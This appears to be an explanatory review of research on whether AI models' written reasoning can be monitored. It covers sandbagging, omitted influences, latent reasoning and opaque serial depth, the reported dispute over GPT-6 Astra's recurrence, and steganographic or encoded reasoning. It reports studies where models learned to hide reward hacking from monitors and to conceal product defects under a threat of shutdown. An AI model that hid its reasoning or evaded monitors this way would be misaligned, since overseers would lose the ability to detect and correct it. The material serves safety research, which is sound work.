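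One test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, did seem to show a decline. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to noise. Late in training, the model had largely stopped responding to the prompt that was supposed to make it sandbag, so many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and the monitor lost points for not identifying them as sandbagging. The researchers now use one batch of samples to decide whether the prompt had a real effect on a problem and a separate batch to compute the score. With this change, too few problems in the later part of the run show a real effect for the researchers to report a score.

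Model size affects how much reading catches because a larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal levels of capability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But the developer has to pay for more computation when the model runs and may have to accept slightly lower capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the monitorability tax.

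The size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, much like the training data, so the small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out how long users would have to wait.

### How well models control what they write

A chain of thought would be less trustworthy if the model could shape it at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, measures this ability, called CoT controllability. Researchers gave 13 reasoning models ordinary problems with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of chains of thought that met the instruction.

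Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, followed the instruction in 2.7% of its chains of thought, compared with 61.9% of its final answers. No leading model in the study exceeded 15.4% in its chains of thought, and the lowest scored 0.1%. The models usually understood the instruction, and they often continued to break it after noting in their reasoning that they were failing to follow it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning and further reinforcement learning both reduced control. In one open model with 7 billion parameters, the score fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the score by up to 4 percentage points.

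Overseers fear that a model will disguise its reasoning for its own purposes, and following a formatting instruction is only a proxy for that ability. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't disguise it in elaborate ways, but the researchers did not test this. They also don't know why control is so low, so they can't say whether it will stay low. OpenAI treats the score as an early warning and began reporting it for new models with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Low control also doesn't rule out other failures. For example, training a model against a monitor could make its reasoning less informative even if the model never chooses to hide anything.

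### Influences that never reach the text

Guan and colleagues write that monitoring can fail either because the text leaves out the relevant information or because it includes that information in a form the monitor cannot follow. Some omissions are harmless, as when a model doing long multiplication doesn't write that 2 × 2 = 4, but leaving out the reason for a decision is more serious.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* drew attention to omissions in models' written reasoning. The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models with openly available weights and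 found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. How a model was trained predicted the rate better than its size did.

These percentages depend partly on how responses are classified. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. An overseer who sees only the final answers would therefore miss many of these acknowledgments.

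The hints in these tests are also so simple that a model doesn't need to reason about them in writing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with hints that took some work to decipher. In 21,272 runs where the model needed to write to use the hint, METR found only three where the text plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed the steps for deciphering it.

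METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not, which would score about 0.96 on OpenAI's scale. It did almost as well on clues simple enough for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. But METR had chosen problems the models could not solve without a clue, so a correct answer with no real derivation would have looked suspicious. Loan decisions lack this warning sign, because a model can make a sensible case for either outcome.

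Reading a model's reasoning can fail even when the model needs to write it out to reach the right answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. They selected cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing. For each case, they removed one attribute from the record and compared the results.

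If the model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, must have depended on the attribute. If the chain of thought mentions this influence in only 5% of correct answers, it omits at least three-quarters of the cases. OpenAI's intervention evaluations estimate the true positive rate in the same way, which would give 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 here. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor.

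Bürger and colleagues tested the possibility that the model needed to write to interpret the laboratory results but could take the patient's sex into account silently at the end. They added the attribute only at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come earlier, with the attribute biasing the written reasoning without appearing in it.

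Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning becomes reliable when the factor of interest itself requires several consecutive reasoning steps, as METR's clues did. On that view, a monitor has a good chance of catching a long plan for sabotage but would probably miss a slight bias. Their experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so they do not show how likely a monitor would be to catch serious misconduct by a leading model. The type of influence also matters. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark on which monitors did worse when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when it shaped the reasoning.

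### Reasoning that people cannot follow

The information may also be in the text but unreadable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese as it worked, and METR found fragments such as "Ear illusions" when it evaluated GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller (2026) try to explain why this happens in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*.

Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between human language and the model's, averaged over prompts. If people always wrote a step one way and the model wrote it that way with probability *p*, the divergence would be −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate worked examples, so Sullivan and Koller can prove that its drift stays below a fixed bound. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers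 sets no such bound, because any text that leads to the right answer earns the same reward.

The proof shows only what could happen, so they also trained three small models on school mathematics in both ways. Other models read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed the answer it would reach. For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning learned through reinforcement was harder to follow. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems before training, there was almost no difference. Drift seems to arise when a model has to discover a new way of solving a task, and developers of leading models train on new tasks. Separate training runs also drifted in different directions, so a model from one run may not reliably interpret the reasoning of a model from another.

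Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model that gives correct answers more consistently than people do counts as having drifted, even if its reasoning is in perfect English. The result therefore doesn't prove that readable reasoning must reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller did not test the result experimentally, and their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

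Some evidence of illegible reasoning has turned out to be unreliable. In a much-cited 2025 result, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts had an average illegibility score of 4.31, and a fifth of them scored 7 or more. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code but used a different company to host the model. The average fell to 2.28, no text scored above 5, and the model answered more questions correctly. The original researcher accepted that a faulty hosting setup had probably contaminated the result.

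Newer models have not clearly become easier to read. *The unintelligibility is ours* notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex reports more language mixing than in earlier models. About 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. A monitor that can process those languages can still read such text. Familiar words with changed meanings are harder to deal with. One of Sullivan and Koller's models, working on a problem about a dog's grooming bill, referred to the cost of the grooming as the cost of the dog, so a monitor could easily read the sentence and still misunderstand it.

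## What performance is lost by keeping reasoning in words?

A model whose wording has drifted still writes down its intermediate results, so a monitor has text to examine. A developer could also build a model that carries its reasoning from one step to the next in activations rather than text, which researchers call latent reasoning, or neuralese. Text can carry less information between steps than activations can, so a developer who insists on text may be giving up some capability or paying more for the same capability.

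### Why words are a narrow channel

By a rough calculation, a token can carry far less information than a model's internal activation. One design analysed in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and activations of 2,048 numbers. Choosing one token conveys at most log₂ 151,936, or about 17, bits. If each number is stored in 16 bits, an activation holds 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits, roughly 1,900 times as much.

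The loss is smaller than that ratio suggests. Much of an activation's capacity may go unused, and a transformer keeps its activations after it writes a token, so each layer can still use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. Only the results of higher layers have to pass through the written token to reach lower ones. Suppose a model is playing chess and its top layers rate three moves almost equally. After it writes one of them, the bottom layers receive that move when they start on the next token, but not how close the other two were. Higher layers can still access the ratings, but they have fewer layers left to use them.

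Reasoning in words has made models much more capable, even though text is a narrow channel. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim credits chain of thought with most of the advances in reasoning over the previous two years. Complexity theory suggests why it helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve efficiently, including a standard form of planning, cannot be solved by computations with few sequential steps, even if each step runs a great many operations in parallel. Writing out its reasoning lets a model take the many sequential steps that planning needs, and latent reasoning would allow the same without the narrow channel of text.

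### Feeding activations back and looping layers

There are two main ways to build a model that doesn't reason in ordinary words. The first is to feed activations back in place of words. COCONUT, a 2024 method from Meta, feeds the last layer's activation back in as the next input instead of writing a token. A 2026 design called the full-bandwidth transformer still writes tokens but passes activations along with them, so the reasoning no longer has to appear in the visible text. The second way is to keep something like words but without their usual meanings. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods of this kind, such as adding new tokens that never appeared in human text or feeding in a blend of several tokens at once.

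The second way, which researchers call recurrent depth, is to run the same layers several times before the model writes each token. This takes more arithmetic per token but no additional weights, so a developer may get better performance from a smaller model. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more reasoning between tokens.

Feeding activations back into the model slows training. Ordinarily, the whole text is available in advance, so a transformer can process every position at once. If each input is an activation from the step before, the steps have to run in order.

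### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth measures how much thinking a design allows between points that people can read, such as written tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the computation into simple operations that take at most two inputs each, such as adding two numbers, and look for the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next. They count operations instead of layers, which would be simpler to count, because layers differ in how much they do and a new architecture may have nothing that clearly counts as one. Strictly, the depth is the length of that chain in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds.

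The smallest example is a network that takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and outputs one number. Only the input and the output are readable.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces any negative result with zero. That takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces negatives with zero (1 step), for a total of 4.
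- The output unit multiplies four inputs and adds the products, which takes 3 steps.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Suppose we loop the network four times, feeding each output back in as the next input and reading only the last one. The opaque depth, or longest unread chain, rises to 4 × 9 = 36, although the network still has 24 weights. If it wrote out each intermediate output in a form people could understand, it would do the same work, but its opaque depth would fall back to 9.

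For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, so a model 27 times larger was only 2.6 times deeper. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps to the largest model's depth. Some designs that reduce the computation a model needs also reduce its depth. An automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, which uses only part of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

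In latent reasoning, each unread step adds the depth of another full pass through the model. If the model can also save activations and build on them in later sessions, neither its size nor the length of its text limits that depth.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens in parallel and then refines them over a series of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives it a depth of 608,016 if people cannot interpret what passes between those steps, which is 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If people can interpret it, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

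Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, propose a rule for settling such cases before training starts. A point in the computation counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, if developers have not since added outputs without human-understandable meaning, and if they have not altered the model to treat the outputs at that point as another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change a point's status, even if it makes the text hard to follow in practice.

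They also give a rough formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, activations of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens. The depth is about *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), with logarithms rounded up. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. The table shows how design changes would affect that model.

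| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Writes out every step | 1 × 4,920 | 4,920 |
| Loops its layers twice | 2 × 4,920 | 9,840 |
| Loops its layers four times | 4 × 4,920 | 19,680 |
| Feeds activations back for 1,000 steps | 1,000 × 4,920 | 4,920,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues report that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Four loops would take the hypothetical model slightly past that depth, and a thousand latent steps would take it to nearly 300 times that depth. How much depth looping adds therefore depends on the design. A developer could replace 120 layers with two passes through 60, which would leave the depth unchanged, or could keep adding loops to increase it.

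The measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high score because of some long chains of very small calculations, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a fault in their definition rather than a reason for concern. More importantly, depth sets only an upper limit on how long silent reasoning can run, and two models of equal depth may differ greatly in how well they use it.

### What lets models do more without writing

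No-CoT capability, which is what a model can solve when it isn't allowed to write out any reasoning, comes closer to measuring that use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 10 November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect both no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, the ability to shape a chain of thought on instruction.

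They found that models trained from base models with lower perplexity tend to have more no-CoT capability. A base model has finished its initial training on text and had no further training. Its perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and equals *e* raised to the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time.

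The link probably exists because people often write down results without their working. If a textbook prints the solution to an equation but leaves out the intermediate lines, a model can predict the solution well only by solving the equation in its activations. Getting better at prediction therefore also means getting better at silent reasoning. Nearly every developer tries to lower perplexity, so no-CoT capability should rise even at a company that never works on recurrence.

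OpenAI also found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. In OpenAI's March result, further reinforcement learning appeared to reduce this control. Both findings may be right, since the effect could depend on the training's rewards and data, but the March result is no longer a good reason to expect control to stay low.

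Model-generated data also offers a way around the limits on depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs could pick up skills it would not have developed by itself. They ask companies to disclose any training on the outputs of models with high opaque depth.

OpenAI calls a model's ability to reason silently and its control over its written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may write out reasoning it could have done silently, where a monitor can read it, and may never try to hide a plan even if it can avoid a word on request. Low scores are not fully reassuring either, because an influence such as a patient's sex can bias a diagnosis without much silent reasoning or any control over the text. Even so, OpenAI concludes that the two proxies together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains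 of thought as they become more intelligent.

Tests by a government body also support this. In May, Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless developers intervened. The institute then began tracking the properties that monitoring depends on each time it tested a leading model before release. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of those properties were weakening, some of them faster than expected. The paper covers more than silent reasoning. It examines whether monitors can catch an agent from its actions, its written reasoning or both, so the trend does not measure the effect of any one architecture.

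### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person who knew about its development. According to Hashim, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with expletives.

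Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He wrote that the depth of the computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. The year before, all three men had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, recommended that developers evaluate and report this property. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report it to the EU's AI Office.

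If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from full latent reasoning, which could multiply depth by hundreds or thousands. The model must still write down much of its work on a long problem. The word "neuralese" covers both looping layers a few times and feeding activations back through a whole task, but looping layers is a much smaller change.

Greenblatt's concern remains, though, because GPT-4 may be the wrong model to compare with. Sheffield and colleagues, including Greenblatt, observe that open models have become only a little deeper since GPT-4, and they think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. For example, if the previous model had 0.7 times GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is almost three times as deep as its predecessor. Even a doubling would equal years of growth at the usual rate. Some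 critics also object to the precedent, whatever the size of the increase. They want a norm against companies trading monitorability for performance, which is easier to defend before any company breaks it.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios, in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), described it as performing better but also being better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged the decrease in monitorability in Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model. It described the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm from misalignment, with monitoring as an additional layer. Sheffield and colleagues call the decrease substantial and its cause unclear. They think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor, but also with other causes, including the steady fall in perplexity.

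### How much capability is at stake

If looping gets the same performance from a smaller model, the developer saves money on every answer, so a company might want to try latent reasoning for that reason alone. But those savings don't show how much better a leading model becomes. Astra's strong results don't show this either, because a new model usually differs from the last one in its data and training as well as its architecture. OpenAI found that some architectures improve silent reasoning, but a model that solves more problems without writing may gain little on hard tasks if it would have written out its reasoning there anyway.

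Reasoning in words does not seem to have held models back much so far. Open models have become far more capable since 2023 while their opaque depth has barely grown, because developers got the extra reasoning steps by having models write more. Writing more has a drawback, the monitorability tax, which could rise as tasks get longer or if latent reasoning works much better at scale than it has in public research.

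A stronger commitment to readable reasoning would also have to address perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects evidence that lower perplexity in base models correlates strongly with greater capability without chain of thought in the finished models, and argues that architectural changes such as looping can add to this capability. The correlation does not prove that lower perplexity causes the gain, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger. If lower perplexity does cause it, avoiding recurrence would slow the growth of silent reasoning but not stop it.

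Stopping that growth would probably mean holding perplexity where it is. OpenAI has separately proposed capping perplexity to pace AI development. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On this estimate, a cap would roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models, particularly if a cap pushed developers to focus entirely on other kinds of training.

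A company that tries to keep silent reasoning at its present level gives up a large part of ordinary progress in pretraining. That is a much larger sacrifice than giving up one architecture, such as looped layers, though the two are easy to confuse. Nobody outside the companies can yet estimate well how much looping would add.

### Redwood's disclosure proposal

Outsiders could judge these tradeoffs better if they knew what companies were building. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the first report about Astra, Redwood Research asks companies to do three things.

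First, companies would regularly publish the approximate opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models, including prototypes used only internally, that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. An outside evaluator would verify the figures but would not need to see the architecture. Interviews with staff and a way for employees to report false statements could be enough. Companies would also say whether their agents exchange activations or store them in shared memories, because some forms of hidden communication add little to depth.

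A company could also, or instead, report how much a new method raises no-CoT capability compared with overall capability. Suppose past models gained 5 points without CoT for every 10 they gained overall. If a new architecture gained 9 for every 10, it would be shifting reasoning out of the text faster than ordinary progress does. This comparison would help separate the effects of recurrence and falling perplexity, which the argument about Astra could not do.

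Second, companies would share their evidence on monitorability and let outside experts check it, perhaps every six months. Redwood Research sketches a stress test in which a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tries to complete the side task without alerting a monitor that reads its chain of thought. Testers would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then train the model to evade the monitor. They could also search real cases of misbehaviour for the largest reasoning step the model did not write down.

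Third, each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described a case where a developer turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum treats readability as one of many considerations, and others may override it. Redwood's proposal would require each company to say in advance when they would override it.

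## Does pressure to be readable lead models to hide meaning in readable text?

A developer that keeps its model's reasoning in text still has to decide whether to grade that text. Customers may dislike reasoning that discusses breaking rules, and regulators may want reasoning that reads well. But if the developer rewards the text for how it looks, training could improve its appearance without changing the model's behaviour.

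### Four kinds of hidden content

A monitor can miss something in a chain of thought for four reasons, which people often confuse. The simplest is that the model leaves a reason out, as with the patient's sex in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid diagnoses. With private shorthand, the information is in the text, but some words have meanings that only the model uses, as with the dog's grooming bill in Sullivan and Koller's experiment. Encoded reasoning goes further, because the text may read smoothly while its working content differs from what an ordinary reader would understand. Steganography means hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary, and it is deliberate if the model does this to keep a reader from noticing.

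Only deliberate steganography requires intent. Training can produce the other three without it, because training reinforces whatever text came before a rewarded answer. Suppose a developer penalises a certain phrase, and the model sometimes happens to write something else that serves the same purpose. Those attempts get more reward, so the substitute becomes more common, even if the model has no representation of a monitor. Intent matters to an overseer who finds such text, because a model that hides things on purpose might change its methods once she starts looking.

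### How much text can hold, and the rewording test

Ordinary text has room for hidden content because writers often choose between wordings that mean the same thing. Where "big" and "large" are equally natural, the choice between them can encode one bit. A passage with forty such choices can hold 40 bits, enough to distinguish about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and still read normally. Real alternatives are seldom equally natural, so they hold less. If one wording appears nine times out of ten, each choice holds only about 0.47 bits, and forty hold about 19. Leakage through a concept bottleneck works in much the same way, with small differences in a score carrying extra information.

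A model may be unable to hide meaning in a text even when the text has room for it. *NEST*, a 2026 test of 34 models, describes steganographic reasoning as requiring a model to compute an intermediate result and fit it into a coherent answer to an unrelated question, both in a single pass through its layers. In OpenAI's March tests, leading models seldom followed even simple formatting instructions in their reasoning.

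Researchers can check for hidden content by having a second model reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, then having the first model answer from the new version. Suppose the reasoning hides 40 bits by choosing between two wordings at each of forty places. If the second model picks between the two at random each time, it destroys all 40 bits. The first model should then do worse if it relied on those bits, and about as well as before if it relied on the ordinary meaning.

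In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its ability to solve mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on encoded reasoning for those problems. However, the test covered only mathematics, and an average can hide rare cases. If a model used encoded reasoning on one problem in a thousand, paraphrasing would lower its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

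What the test can detect also depends on the kind of hidden content.

| Kind | Does it need intent? | Would rewording spoil the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a reason out | No | No, because the reason was never in the text |
| Private shorthand | No | Often, if the rewrite takes the words at face value |
| Encoded reasoning | No | Yes, if the content depends on the wording |
| Deliberate steganography | Yes | Only if the answer depends on the message |

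Reasoning may contain hidden meaning even if rewording it doesn't lower the model's accuracy. The model might have left a message for another model that its own answer doesn't depend on, or encoded its reasoning in something that the rewording preserves. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model hid anything either, because rewording can lose a number or break a harmless abbreviation. To judge the size of a drop, researchers need to reword plain reasoning in the same way and compare the results.

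Anthropic also tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without giving it away. On one test, SHADE-Arena, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers the rate low but the change notable. The model's true ability could be higher, because the test describes the secret task in the prompt. The model may be more likely to mention a task from its prompt than a goal it learned in training.

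### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

The best-known evidence that pressure leads models to hide their reasoning comes from OpenAI. Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor checked its reasoning for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn reward, for example by making tests pass without writing working code. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post that reviews the arguments on both sides, the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

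Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions cheating. On a problem it cannot solve honestly, an honest attempt earns 0, cheating openly earns 1 − 1 = 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so training favours hiding the cheating. If the developer instead fixes the tests so that cheating fails, the model gains nothing by hiding it.

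One objection is that Baker and colleagues' monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions. They did this to study the pressure on the text by itself, but Josh Levy argues, in a comment that the post discusses, that it also made hiding the intent the easiest option. A monitor that also saw the code edits might have made it easier for the model to solve the problem honestly. An Anthropic experiment lends this some support. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip harmful changes into code. The model could use its reasoning to do better against a monitor that read only the code, or against one that also read the reasoning. When they trained it against both monitors at once, it could not do this without alerting the one that read its reasoning.

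Baker and colleagues' result also doesn't show whether the model encoded its plan in the text or just stopped mentioning it. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) tested this by penalising particular strings in reasoning that the models needed to reach their answers. The models stopped using those strings, and related strings that the researchers had not penalised, but continued to reason through the text. This is encoded reasoning, and nothing in the set-up required the models to intend to hide anything. But the models were small, and the monitor only searched for strings. A monitor that understood the task might have followed the altered text.

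Such encoding was also hard to produce. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, which describes some of the groundwork for that paper, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model learned to encode reasoning it needed for a simple task. But most attempts failed because the model either never found a workable encoding or exploited a flaw in the monitor instead.

Later work found that hiding can arise without direct pressure on the reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite a study in which grading only the outputs taught models to obscure their reasoning, even on tasks outside the training. They also reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026), who trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents. The documents first taught the model to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor and the threat of shutdown if the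 monitor detected reasoning about concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning. Afterwards the model denied a known defect in 55.6% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 39.5% of the denials. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing deliberate concealment because the documents supplied a motive, although they had also taught the model to deceive customers.

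### Pressure by accident

Developers can put pressure on reasoning without meaning to. Anthropic found that a technical error had let the code that computes rewards read the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved only computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

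Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the problem. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning that shouldn't be there, the chance that a random 100 include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But an earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For such cases, Redwood suggests an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and tests whether the reward changes.

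Redwood thinks this kind of training mostly weakens a model's habit of writing out its reasoning and does much less to reduce its need to do so. If so, a monitor would still have a good chance of seeing a long plan but would miss many casual admissions. Ryan Greenblatt, in the same post, suspects the accidents matter less than an indirect effect. Anthropic's models do not sharply separate their reasoning from their answers, so training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning. New models also start by learning from older models' transcripts and could inherit their omissions.

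OpenAI has graded reasoning by accident too. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised about deploying the affected models.

### Rewarding text for being informative

Anwar and colleagues also trained on reasoning text to make it more useful to a monitor. They rewarded mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

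Suppose a model approves half of a set of similar loan applications and rejects the other half. Before reading the model's reasoning on one of them, an overseer has one bit of uncertainty about the decision. If the reasoning always makes the decision clear, the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If the model writes the same paragraph about careful lending either way, it is 0. If the reasoning lets her predict both approvals and rejections correctly 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits.

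To estimate this in training, Anwar and colleagues have the model answer the same prompt several times. They then compare each output's probability after its own reasoning text with its average probability after all the sampled texts. If "approve" has a probability of 0.9 after its own text and 0.1 after the only other one, the average is 0.5, and the reward is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If both texts give it a probability of 0.5, the reward is 0. For longer outputs, they divide the result by the output's length. They also cap the reward for texts that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

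The model supplies these probabilities, so a code that only the model could read would earn the same reward as plain English. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper from the same group, argues more generally that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring, because the monitor must also be able to extract the information. Translations of activations have a similar weakness, since a false description can still let a second model rebuild the activation.

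Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given text. If the original model was equally likely to approve or reject after a certain paragraph, and the trained model nearly always approves after it, the paragraph has acquired a new meaning and the penalty applies. This discourages new codes but does not rule them out, and it offers no protection against a code the original model already used.

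The researchers tested the method on models whose reasoning they or others had deliberately degraded. For the coding experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass visible tests while evading a monitor, then chose a version that often cheated and hid the cheating.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, after pressure from a monitor | Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
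| | Cheats the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support, after the invented documents | Denials of a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| | Denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rates shows that the share of outputs that misbehaved and got past the monitor fell from about 85% to 17% in coding and from about 34% to 2% in customer support. Most of the improvement in coding came from the model cheating less rather than from more candid text, and the monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining cheats. Without the penalty for changed meanings, the monitor caught more cheats (54.5%) but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest programs, compared with 3.9% with the penalty.

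In a third test, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered its score for coverage and legibility on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.

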